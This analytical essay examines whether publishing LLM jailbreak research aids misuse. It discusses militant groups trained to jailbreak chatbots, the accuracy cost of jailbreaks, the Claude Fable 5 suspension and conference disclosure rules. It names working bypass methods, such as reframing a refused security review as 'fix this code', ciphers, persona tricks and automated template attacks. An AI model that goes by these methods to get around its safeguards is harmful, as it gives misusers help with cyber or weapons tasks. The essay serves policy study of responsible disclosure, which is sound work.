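The most detailed public account concerns Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in northeastern Nigeria. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that Antonia Juelich, of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members. Both factions had set up AI teams, each with five to 20 people according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. ADF Magazine quotes her conclusion that AI "aided in attack planning, weapons troubleshooting, and the design of explosive devices".

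Commanders learned jailbreaking from foreign operatives, according to accounts relayed in HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The operatives reportedly held training sessions between 2023 and 2025, handed out laptops, and explained how to prompt and jailbreak the models. Between 30 and 50 leaders and fighters attended one session.

It is unclear whether the trainers got their methods from a paper, a forum or their own experiments. Simple jailbreaks worked on many models in those years, so a group with paid subscriptions and time to practice could have managed without academic attacks. The militants may also have been able to get some of the chatbots' help elsewhere. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* mentions that they drew on the internet and on foreign and homegrown expertise as well.

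Still, the training sessions are a reason to worry about releases. In the worked example, only 30% of the people without another route could use the Docket code. If one trainer can read a paper and teach the method to 50 commanders, the share who can use it could be much higher than the commanders' own skills would suggest.

There is less evidence about Russian cybercriminals. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention in passing that these criminals have used jailbreaks in cyberattacks, but don't describe the jailbreaks or say where they came from. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic caught Chinese state-sponsored hackers using Claude to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies. It doesn't link the campaign to a published attack. A state group has the resources to develop its own prompts, so a public release would probably have made little difference to it.

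Other misuse may not involve a jailbreak. DW describes a 16-year-old in Finland who wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help before stabbing classmates in May 2025. A chatbot might help write much of a manifesto without detecting its purpose.

None of these accounts shows that an academic release made an attack possible. They are weak evidence that releases are harmless, though, because investigators rarely have a reason to trace a prompt to its source. Techniques also pass both ways between hobbyists and academics. Hobbyists spread the "DAN" prompts, which told a model to act as an unrestricted alter ego, before academics studied them. A misuser may later learn the same idea from a paper, a forum post or both.

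Creo and colleagues' study of real conversations offers some indirect evidence. Their warning about academic attacks implies that simpler methods were enough for most people. But their data came from 2025 or earlier, and misusers will have more reason to read papers if the simple methods stop working on the best models.

Developers could provide much better evidence by reporting how many of the accounts they banned had used published attacks, but none seems to publish such a figure. The figure would still miss people who use downloaded models and people the developer never catches.

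### Whether jailbroken answers are any good

A jailbreak can get a model to comply but spoil the answer. StrongREJECT, a benchmark from 2024, scores answers by how specific and convincing they are, so a model that agrees to help and then rambles gets a low score. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss on questions with known answers, including school mathematics. If a model ordinarily gets a share $A_0$ of the questions right and a jailbreak reduces that to $A_J$, the jailbreak tax is

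$$\frac{A_0 - A_J}{A_0}$$

A model that falls from 80% correct to 60% under a jailbreak has lost a quarter of its accuracy, a "jailbreak tax" of 25%. Some jailbreaks in the study reduced accuracy by as much as 91%. An attack's success rate was a poor guide to its tax, so the attacks that succeeded most often didn't necessarily produce the best answers. More capable models lost about as much as weaker ones.

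Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about capable models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. The Anthropic team tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly about biology. Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when the team let it think for as long as possible. In that setting, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored higher on every set than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

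Much of the loss came from ciphers. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks encoded the request and the answer, and Haiku often failed because it couldn't decode the question. Role-play and similar tricks caused a loss of less than 10% in the four stronger models, and GCG's suffixes caused almost none in any of the five. The 2025 study used older models and a different set of attacks, which may explain why the results differ. Zhu and colleagues' results are the better guide for decisions about releases today.

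Jailbreaks may lower a model's performance for misusers somewhat more than these figures suggest. For each jailbreak, Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the highest score. Misusers don't have the right answers, so they can't pick the best version this way. The questions were also short. In a preliminary test on a task that required the model to take actions, a selection of jailbreaks lowered the performance of an Opus 4.6 variant by 40%.

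Zhu and colleagues also tested Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the attack whose code and key details the UK AI Security Institute withheld. They ran it against the classifiers that protect three Claude models and then sent 25 harmful biology requests. Between 92% and 100% got through, and the attack lowered the models' accuracy by less than 5%. The next-best attack got 84% through on two of the models and lowered accuracy by 10% to 14%. A few complicated ciphers also got past the classifiers fairly often, but they lowered the model's accuracy by about a third. The classifiers stopped nearly everything else.

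The institute's attack therefore had no good substitute among the other jailbreaks, even though these included private reports to Anthropic and attacks by government testers. This is the strongest evidence so far that releasing a particular attack in full would have provided real marginal uplift. However, the test scored each exchange separately, so a developer that monitors many requests together might still have caught someone developing the attack.

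Accuracy on science questions is only an indirect measure of how much a model can help with a weapon. Timm and colleagues checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct. A biologist reviewed some of the answers that Rich Barton-Cooper's template got from Gemini and Grok. The biologist found that the instructions were sometimes incomplete or scientifically wrong, but that the answers also contained extensive detail that someone could act on.

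### What novices achieved in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models help novices with practical work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One had the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks modeled on the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

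Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

The companies' safety classifiers were off during the trial, which did not test jailbreaks. Participants therefore had roughly the access they would get from a jailbreak that defeats the classifiers without making the answers worse. A published jailbreak of the same models would probably have helped these novices no more than that access did.

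The participants' experiences suggest why the models helped so little. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because videos show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. In the cloning task, which involves assembling pieces of DNA, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Over the weeks, people who had the models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped them.

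But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. On the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, though chance could explain that gap. People with models also tended to get further through each task. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

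If the 18 people in the worked example resembled the volunteers and had the same laboratory, about 1.2 of them would finish the core tasks with the internet alone. Hong and colleagues' central estimate for those tasks is a ratio of 1.32, which would raise that number to 1.6. The top of their range, 2.35, would raise it to 2.8. On the central estimate, the release would add less than half a person, so counting all 18 who got answers would greatly overstate the harm.

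Real misusers would have to find their own laboratory, but they could take longer than eight weeks. The models have improved since, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

The result also applies only to hands-on work. In Zhang's study, novices worked on biology problems at a computer, spending up to 13 hours on some of them, and were 4.16 times as accurate with models as with the internet alone. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. Cyberattacks require no laboratory work, so the laboratory trial gives little reason to think that jailbreaks wouldn't help with them.

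### When stronger attacks are already public

Researchers often defend a release by pointing out that stronger attacks are already public, as Shah and colleagues did when they released their trained attackers. This defense holds only if the same users could run those public attacks against the same target. A weaker attack that anyone can paste in can still add to misuse if the stronger one takes a specialist a week to run, and so can any working attack if the developer has already fixed the public one.

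The argument can also be right about each paper and wrong about all of them together. Suppose 20 attacks are public, and each has an independent 10% chance of working on a new model. The chance that at least one works is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.878$$

Without the twentieth paper, the chance would be 86.5%, so its author can truthfully say that it added only 1.4 percentage points. Each of the other 19 authors can say the same about their own paper. But if none of the 20 authors had published, the chance would be zero. Measured this way, the 20 contributions add up to 27 points, which leaves 61 points that no author counts.

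An author can fairly defend a single release by replying that the other 19 papers will stay public whatever happens to this one. That defense doesn't work for a conference or laboratory setting a policy for many papers, because the policy affects the whole collection.

The argument also gets weaker as older attacks stop working. If fixes reduced each of the 19 older attacks to a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be about 17%. A new attack with a 10% chance would then raise the total to about 26%. This increase of about 8 points is about six times what the same attack added before. If 0DIN's counts are a reliable sign, older attacks are already losing their effect on Anthropic's models.

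Published techniques can also make one another more useful. The AI agent in *Claudini*, for example, made most of its gains by combining and tuning published attacks. FAR.AI's toolkit includes 21 supporting techniques, such as giving the model a persona, and each can be switched on or off in an attack. Adding one more would roughly double the number of possible combinations, already over 100 million, though the danger wouldn't double because most combinations fail. An author who considers only how well a technique works alone may miss what it adds to the others.

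Developers can make the same excuse as authors. A company whose model is easy to break could argue that fixing it would achieve little, since misusers can go to another model. Timm and colleagues describe misusers switching models in this way and conclude that every leading model should meet a minimum standard.

If developers did meet such a standard, each new published attack would add more to misuse. In the worked example, if fixes reduced the share of people with another route from 90% to 50%, releasing the same Docket code would give harmful help to 90 people instead of 18.

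## How the power of the target model changes the answer

A jailbreak can't make a model do anything beyond its abilities. On one view, fully releasing an attack like GCG was nearly harmless in 2023, when chatbots could give an attacker little useful information. The same release is harder to defend now that the best models can do skilled work.

But a misuser gains from a jailbreak only if it beats their other options. Let $C_J$ be what they can do with the jailbroken model, and $C_0$ what they can do with everything else available, including open-weight models. The gain is

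$$G = \max(0,\ C_J - C_0)$$

A published jailbreak for a weak model gives an attacker almost nothing, because a search engine is about as useful. The same is true of a very capable model if anyone can download an equally capable one. The risk of publishing therefore rises and falls with the gap between the leading models and the freely available ones.

### What leading models could do by mid-2026

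OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is the safety report for three models that the company made widely available in July. OpenAI treats all three as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. In biology and chemistry, that level means a model could help a novice make a known threat. In cybersecurity tests, the two larger models, Sol and Terra, found software flaws and pieces of exploits but could not carry out a whole attack on their own against a well-defended target. OpenAI judged that they fell short of "Critical", its highest level.

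Anthropic's Mythos model went further in some tests. Kahn (2026) reports in *Fix this code* that it can find several flaws and chain them together without human help. It was also the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that no model had completed the second simulation, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, when the institute tested GPT-5.5, the predecessor of GPT-5.6.

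The institute also tested GPT-5.5's safeguards and developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. The jailbreak worked on every cyber request that OpenAI had flagged as malicious. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version was effective.

The institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol over several rounds, reporting jailbreaks that OpenAI then tried to fix. It found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model work through long tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits, and they didn't seem to lower its scores on public tests of offensive skill. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expects more testing to find similar ones.

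An outside attacker would probably need longer than the institute's testers, who could read the exact wording of the safety policy, follow the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and see at once how the classifiers had labeled each attempt. FAR.AI had no such help in its leaderboard tests, which may be why it found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's own search gives a better idea of how useful a jailbreak would be. The company spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the ordinary model. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time at first and never after OpenAI added further mitigations.

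This particular jailbreak left almost all of the model's ability available to a misuser. OpenAI designed its safeguards to prevent catastrophic attacks, for example on industrial control systems or international banks, and to stop moderately skilled people from using the model against large numbers of poorly defended targets. Moderately skilled attackers might not find a universal jailbreak themselves, so posting one before the fix would have been serious.

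### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity program.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a Luta Security blog post by the company's founder, Katie Moussouris, describes what they did. The researchers gave the model open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws planted in it. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues, but it complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then took several manual steps to turn the results into scripts that tested the repairs.

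Kahn reports that the US government learned of the findings partly through a phone call between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and the White House. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. The company had no quick way to check anyone's nationality, so it switched the models off for everybody.

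Anthropic trained a new classifier while it negotiated. On June 26 the government allowed a set of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and the model became available again the next day. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong.

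### Was the jailbreak dangerous?

Anthropic's defense was that the gain, $G$, was zero because weaker models could do the same. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out the irony that Anthropic, after months of warning how dangerous models of this class were, now had to argue that existing models could do similar things. The two positions are compatible if, as Anthropic claims, the jailbreak reached only a small part of what the underlying model can do.

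About 100 security professionals took Anthropic's side in an open letter organized by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook. They wrote that other models, including Chinese ones, could review code similarly. Their letter is good evidence about what those models can do but weaker evidence about the Amazon report, because Moussouris, who also signed, says her colleagues hadn't read the report. She believed she was the only outside expert who had. She is well qualified to judge it, having designed disclosure programs for Microsoft and the Pentagon, but she read it at Anthropic's request.

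Moussouris went further than Anthropic and argued that this wasn't a jailbreak. People who defend software need a model to repair a flaw, explain the repair and write a test to confirm that it works. She thought the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She was partly right, because Anthropic blocked the technique but the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's 99% figure covers only the technique as Amazon described it, so a reworded version might still get through.

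Anthropic describes everything the technique unlocked as routine defensive work. However, it also lists exploit development, under "high-risk dual use", among the things Fable 5 should block, and in one case the model wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw. This discrepancy may arise because programmers have to try to trigger a flaw to check that a repair works, so a good test can look a lot like an exploit. If so, no classifier can block all exploit code without also blocking some useful tests.

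### What is unclear about the government's reasons

The order cited national security but gave no details. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that if the government recalled models for flaws like this, no leading developer could release a new model.

The signatories of the open letter understood the government to be arguing that Fable 5 offered uplift that other models did not. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic added a classifier, which is consistent with a real security concern. Kahn also cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source blamed politics, saying that the administration saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's decision to consult her may have contributed to the order. A single anonymous source is weak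 evidence for this. Kahn adds that it is unclear why Amazon tested Fable 5 and when it first told Anthropic.

The government gained some lasting influence from the episode. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that reportedly records that Anthropic agreed to collaborate on future releases and report malicious activity. The government also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, so at first only a small group of partners received it.

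All this followed from a report that hardly anyone outside Amazon, Anthropic and the government had read. Customers can normally keep using a product during coordinated disclosure, but here they lost access for more than two weeks because of a flaw that Anthropic considers minor. Researchers who find a jailbreak in a powerful model may now hesitate to report it to a government, and developers may insist even more strongly on nondisclosure agreements.

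Moussouris published the key phrase while Fable 5 was offline, and the press repeated it. If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, this did almost no harm even though the underlying model was among the most capable in the world.

### Pliny's separate claims

Pliny the Liberator also claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 that week, and some accounts mix up the two events. Hall, writing for the bounty program 0DIN, calls Pliny's widely shared post the immediate cause of the government's order. Anthropic and Moussouris trace the order to the Amazon report instead. Their account is more convincing because both had read that report, although Pliny's post may have added to the government's alarm.

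According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny described using several AI agents to write prompts and posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. A spokesperson said Pliny had got past the model's conversational refusals, which is possible with nearly every language model, but hadn't disabled the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse. Some of the answers contained only general information from public sources, and others had not come from Fable 5.

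Fable 5 routes sensitive requests to Opus 4.8, so an attacker may think they have jailbroken the stronger model when the weaker one is answering. Anthropic didn't say this happened to Pliny, but researchers should check which model answered before judging how dangerous their jailbreak is.

Pliny has a history of publishing jailbreaks immediately. Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) reproduces a post from August 2025 in which Pliny announced a jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models and listed a nerve agent and malware among the results. OpenAI had just opened a $500,000 contest for people who reported new risks in those models, but Pliny went public instead. Since the GPT-OSS models are open-weight, a private report couldn't have protected the copies people had already downloaded.

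### A draft scale for jailbreak severity

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic adds up a jailbreak's scores on four axes to get its level.

| Axis | Low score | High score | What changes if someone posts a secret jailbreak |
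|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output that could do severe damage | Nothing |
| Breadth of capability gain | Works on a single software flaw | Works on many targets and kinds of attack | Nothing |
| Ease of weaponization | Takes skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try | May rise if the post includes a finished prompt or tool |
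| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | Public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | Rises from zero to the maximum |

The last row expresses the case for withholding as a score. Suppose the Docket researchers had found a cyber jailbreak and told only the developer. Its discoverability score would be zero, but posting it the next day would raise the score to the maximum, even though the model hadn't changed. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" means five and the post moves the jailbreak up two levels, publication makes it 25 times as serious.

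However, a jailbreak with zero capability gain stays at CJS-0 no matter how public it is. If weaker models really could do everything in the Amazon report, posting the technique would not have raised its severity.

The capability score can also fall as other tools improve. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that would have been serious in December 2021 scores zero today.

This suggests that researchers could withhold some jailbreaks only until freely available models can do whatever the jailbreak unlocks. For cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, that may not take long. In June, Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight systems to match Fable and Mythos within months, and a July post by Moussouris described Chinese models as accelerating, partly by learning from American ones. But if the jailbreak also works on the developer's next model, researchers would have to wait for freely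 available models to catch up again.

A jailbreak gets a discoverability score of zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, even if it was easy to find. The UK institute often found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol within hours. Each would score zero as long as the institute kept it confidential, although an attacker might already have found it independently. The scale therefore assumes that keeping a jailbreak quiet keeps it from attackers, which is part of what people dispute about publication.

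Anthropic also has an interest in how jailbreaks are scored. It wrote the draft soon after the government took two of its products off the market over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered trivial, and a scale that scores a jailbreak at zero when a weaker model can do the same supports that view. A company that scores its own products could look for a weaker model that matches the result and close the case. It could also blame researchers for raising the severity by publishing, and it may have a say in who counts as a "trusted reporter".

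The draft includes one protection against low scores. Reviewers can raise the level above the calculated result, for example when no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it. That doesn't help if the capability score was too low. An outside body could rerun the comparison with weaker models, but it would need the prompts and transcripts.

### Publish for weak models, withhold for strong ones?

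One simple rule is to release attacks on weak models in full and withhold attacks on strong ones. It would have allowed GCG to be published in full in 2023 and kept a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol private until OpenAI had fixed it, and both results seem reasonable.

The rule gives the wrong result for the Amazon report. It would keep the technique private because the model was one of the most powerful available, even though the technique apparently unlocked nothing that weaker models couldn't do. A better rule would compare what the jailbreak gets out of the model with what people could get elsewhere.

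Even a rule based on what the jailbreak unlocks is hard to apply to techniques that keep working on later models. Rich Barton-Cooper's universal jailbreak, described in *From safety research prompt to cross model universal*, combined techniques that had been public for years. Each may have looked harmless when it came out because models were weak then, but together they got past the safeguards of several leading models. 0DIN's catalog gives a rough idea of how often single attacks keep working. If the 11 jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5 were among the 130 that had worked on Opus 4.7, about one in 12 still worked after two generations of improvements.

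Techniques can survive into stronger models, but this doesn't clearly favor withholding them. Publishing an attack while models are weak gives developers time to train against it before stronger models arrive, and it makes a secret jailbreak less valuable to an attacker who is saving it for one of those models. These benefits depend on developers testing each new model against old techniques, including combinations of them.

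At present, it is also mostly developers who decide which models count as strong. OpenAI rates its own models, and Anthropic decides when a flaw is so hard to find that Fable 5 should not help with it. Outsiders usually can't repeat these tests, which require the model without its safeguards. If researchers had to keep quiet about jailbreaks of highly rated models, a company with an embarrassing jailbreak would have a reason to rate its model high. Government testers have better access than other outsiders and less commercial interest than developers, but the order against Fable 5 shows that officials can also act on a judgment they don't explain.

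A single capability threshold also wouldn't suit both cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI argues that broad access to AI cyber skills currently helps defenders more than attackers, since models are better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks, but it warns that this advantage may shrink. Anyone who maintains software can use a model to look for flaws and patch them. Biology has no patch that millions of people could install within a week, so a biological jailbreak offers most defenders very little. The laboratory trial with mid-2025 models found little benefit for novices either, but stronger models may help them more, and the potential harm is much larger. That supports withholding biological jailbreaks at a lower level of capability than cyber ones.

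Even in cybersecurity, defenders benefit mainly from the model and only sometimes from a jailbreak. Fable 5's classifiers are deliberately set to block many requests that are probably harmless, so some defenders would welcome a way around them. OpenAI lets vetted defenders apply for fewer restrictions, which gives them much of the same help without a public jailbreak. That doesn't help people who can't pass the vetting, such as an anonymous volunteer who maintains a small open-source project.

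OpenAI also distinguishes between universal and narrow cyber jailbreaks. It expects a serious cyberattack to take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, so an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each one faces costs that rise exponentially. Suppose a trick works on 90% of exchanges, independently, and the attack takes 50 of them. The chance of getting through all 50 without a refusal is

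$$0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$$

That is only one chance in 200, but the low odds matter only if a refusal stops the attacker, for instance because the developer bans the account. If the attacker can try again, 50 successful exchanges take about 56 tries on average, and the trick is nearly as useful as one that always works. The danger of publishing an unreliable jailbreak of a strong model therefore depends a great deal on whether the developer watches for repeated attempts and acts on them.

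## What conferences require of attack papers

Researchers usually judge for themselves how dangerous a release would be before they post a paper. Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, and the reviewers there are often the first outsiders with any power to object. A conference can reject a paper or ask for changes, but it can't stop the authors from posting the paper elsewhere.

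### Rules at the machine-learning conferences

The main general conferences in machine learning are NeurIPS (2026), ICML and ICLR. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the leading conferences on language technology, and ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* covers how reviewers for those conferences should raise ethical concerns. The table gives the 2026 rules for every conference except ICLR, for which it gives the 2027 rules. Submissions for ICLR 2027 closed in September 2026.

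| Conference | What authors must write about ethics | Who can raise a concern | Code and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | A checklist that covers ethics and social impact, but no separate section | Reviewers and area chairs | Code encouraged, and enough information to reproduce the results expected |
| ICML | An impact statement, for which a stock text is often enough | Reviewers and area chairs | Code encouraged, and its availability counts in the decision |
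| ICLR | An acknowledgment of the code of ethics, with an optional ethics statement | Reviewers | Code encouraged |
| ACL conferences | A checklist, with an optional ethics section | Reviewers | The checklist covers reproducibility |

At ICML, ethical concerns that reviewers raise go to an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the reviews of a group of papers. ICML tells area chairs to dismiss a concern if its link to the paper is tenuous, for example if someone might one day misuse a purely theoretical advance. Area chairs can settle other concerns with the authors or send the paper to two ethics reviewers, who suggest remedies. If the ethics reviewers find a problem with no remedy, an ethics chair gives a third opinion.

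At NeurIPS and ICML, the program chairs, who run the selection, can reject a paper on ethical grounds "in extreme cases", however good the science is. Ethics reviewers can't reject a paper, but ordinary reviewers can cause a rejection by giving a low score over ethics. ICML reserves its two highest scores for papers with no unaddressed ethical considerations and lists such considerations among the reasons for giving the lowest score. Reviewers who share Javier Rando's view of jailbreak papers would turn many of them down for lack of novelty before considering ethics.

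The usual remedy is a better discussion of the risks. In its *Research Ethics*, ICML expects authors to identify risks directly associated with their methods and to explain their decisions. It encourages but doesn't require them to propose ways of reducing those risks. Authors don't have to cover every speculative misuse of a general-purpose method. That exception might apply to a new search algorithm that happens to produce good jailbreaks, but it wouldn't apply to the Docket attack, which is designed to get harmful answers.

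NeurIPS has a more specific rule for papers that expose a security vulnerability, which says authors should follow "the responsible disclosure procedures of the system owners". Developers set these procedures, and that can cause problems. An author who signed one of the open-ended nondisclosure agreements in OpenAI's or Anthropic's bounty programs might be unable to submit the work, and one who reports to a company like xAI might never get a real answer. A conference could avoid both problems by asking authors to notify the developer and then wait a fixed period.

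NeurIPS also prohibits circulating work that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity". Reviewers apparently don't apply this rule literally, since they would then have to reject many jailbreak papers, and NeurIPS published TAP, one of the best-known automated attacks, in its 2024 proceedings.

### Rules at the security conferences

Security researchers have published attacks for much longer, and their conferences ask for more. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) compared the 2026 rules of six security conferences. The table shows their reading of the three most relevant. "Conditional" means the conference only encourages the item, or requires it only in certain cases.

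| Item | USENIX Security | IEEE Security and Privacy | ACM CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section with an ethics heading | Required | Required | Conditional |
| Analysis of who is affected | Required | No rule | Conditional |
| Weighing of benefits and harms | Required | Conditional | Conditional |
| Ways of reducing harm | Required | Conditional | Conditional |
| Discussion of misuse | Conditional | No rule | Conditional |
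| Coordinated disclosure of flaws | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Possible rejection for non-compliance | Yes | Yes | Yes |

USENIX Security has the strictest requirements. Authors must say who could gain or lose from the research, weigh the harms and explain why they decided to go ahead. They must also describe how they reduced the harms or list the ones that remain. ACM CCS applies the USENIX requirements to papers that raise ethical questions.

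A USENIX submission on Docket would therefore have to consider the assistant's developer, its customers and the possible victims of a weapon. The authors could still propose to publish all 84 working forms, admit that they had found no way to reduce the danger, and explain why they thought publication was worthwhile. That would cover everything on the list, although the reviewers might not accept their reasons.

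None of the six conferences requires every paper to discuss misuse. This is reasonable for a conference that also receives papers on encryption or network speed, but it means someone has to decide which papers must discuss it.

### Open science against restraint

Conferences also want readers to be able to check results, which favors releasing more detail. Under the NeurIPS code of ethics, researchers should control access to models with a high risk of misuse, and every submission should include enough information for someone else to reproduce the results. Both recommendations appear in the same list.

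Authors can partly reconcile these rules, because NeurIPS accepts a description in place of the code. But some papers also leave steps out of the description. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, deliberately made Boundary Point Jailbreaking hard to rebuild from its paper. The harder such omissions make a method to reproduce, the more clearly the paper breaks a rule that readers must be able to reproduce it.

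ICML's scoring creates a similar problem, because reviewers can mark a paper down for inadequate reproducibility or for incompletely addressed ethical considerations. An attack paper may lose points for reproducibility if its authors withhold the code, or for ethics if they release it. ICML encourages authors to submit code and takes its availability into account, and its author instructions include no exception for dangerous code.

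Authors who want to show reviewers everything and redact the paper later also need to know what each conference makes public. In 2026 ICML began publishing the original submission of every accepted paper, including supplementary files, alongside the final version. ICML adopted the policy to improve accountability, and it lets readers see what changed during review. But if the Docket researchers uploaded their 84 forms for reviewers to test, planning to remove them before publication, the forms would still become public if ICML accepted the paper.

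ICLR makes even more public. After the decisions, it releases every submission, including rejected and withdrawn ones, along with any code uploaded with the paper. Authors can't delete a paper after the deadline. If ICLR rejected Docket as too dangerous, the paper would still be on the conference's submission site. To share code more safely, authors can wait until discussion opens and post a link that only their paper's reviewers and area chairs can see.

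NeurIPS requires reviewers to keep submitted code confidential, and rejected papers stay private unless their authors choose to make them public. Docket could show NeurIPS reviewers the forms with less risk, but its authors would still have to trust everyone who handled the paper.

### An attack paper with both appendices

*Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from June, has one appendix on open science and another on ethics. It describes UniAttack, a program that combines the effective parts of earlier attacks into reusable templates. In the paper's tests, UniAttack succeeded more often than the attacks it was compared with and used less than 5% as many tokens per success.

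In the open-science appendix, they cite the ACM CCS policy and release the program, a library of attack features, the finished templates, and a demonstration script that runs once the user supplies access to a model. For safety, they left a blank in each template where the harmful request would go, and they encrypted the file of the models' answers and gave the password only to reviewers.

Encrypting the answers makes sense, since some could be dangerous in themselves. Leaving a blank in the template for the harmful request achieves much less, because someone who wants to misuse a model already has a request in mind, and the template is the part that takes skill to write. The release also includes a set of harmful requests from an existing public benchmark. A UniAttack user only has to fill in the blank, whereas readers of the Italian poetry study still had to write their own harmful poem.

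Wang and colleagues say in their ethics appendix that they sent technical reports to OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on January 21, 2026. That gave the developers more than four months before the preprint appeared, far longer than the few days that the GCG team gave. But the disclosure process was still going on when they submitted the paper, and they don't say there whether anyone had fixed anything. They argue that defenders need the templates to understand which combinations get past their filters. That argument is fair, but it supports giving the templates to defenders more than it supports giving them to everybody.

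One university's review office advised that an attack study didn't need approval from an institutional review board, which checks research on human subjects, because the study had none. These boards exist mainly to protect the people in an experiment, so an attack paper can meet its university's requirements without anyone there considering what strangers might do with the code.

### What authors report in practice

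*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, a 2025 journal article by Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, examined 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on the security of language technology. The researchers searched ACL's archive for terms such as "adversarial" and "backdoor". Among other things, they recorded whether each paper discussed ethics or misuse and whether its authors had told the affected companies about flaws. They concluded that reducing harm and disclosing flaws responsibly, both standard practice in cybersecurity, were not widespread. They left out preprints, so the sample doesn't include GCG.

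The team compares many of these researchers to "gray hat" hackers, who break into systems without permission but mean well. Nobody has hired them to look for flaws, and they are not directly accountable to the people a flaw could hurt, so they have to rely on their own sense of what is right.

This finding creates a problem for the ACL conferences. ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* defines a substantial ethical issue as an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of the field. If most researchers don't notify developers, a paper whose authors notified nobody is within the norm. The guidelines acknowledge that norms change, but reviewers who apply this test strictly won't change them.

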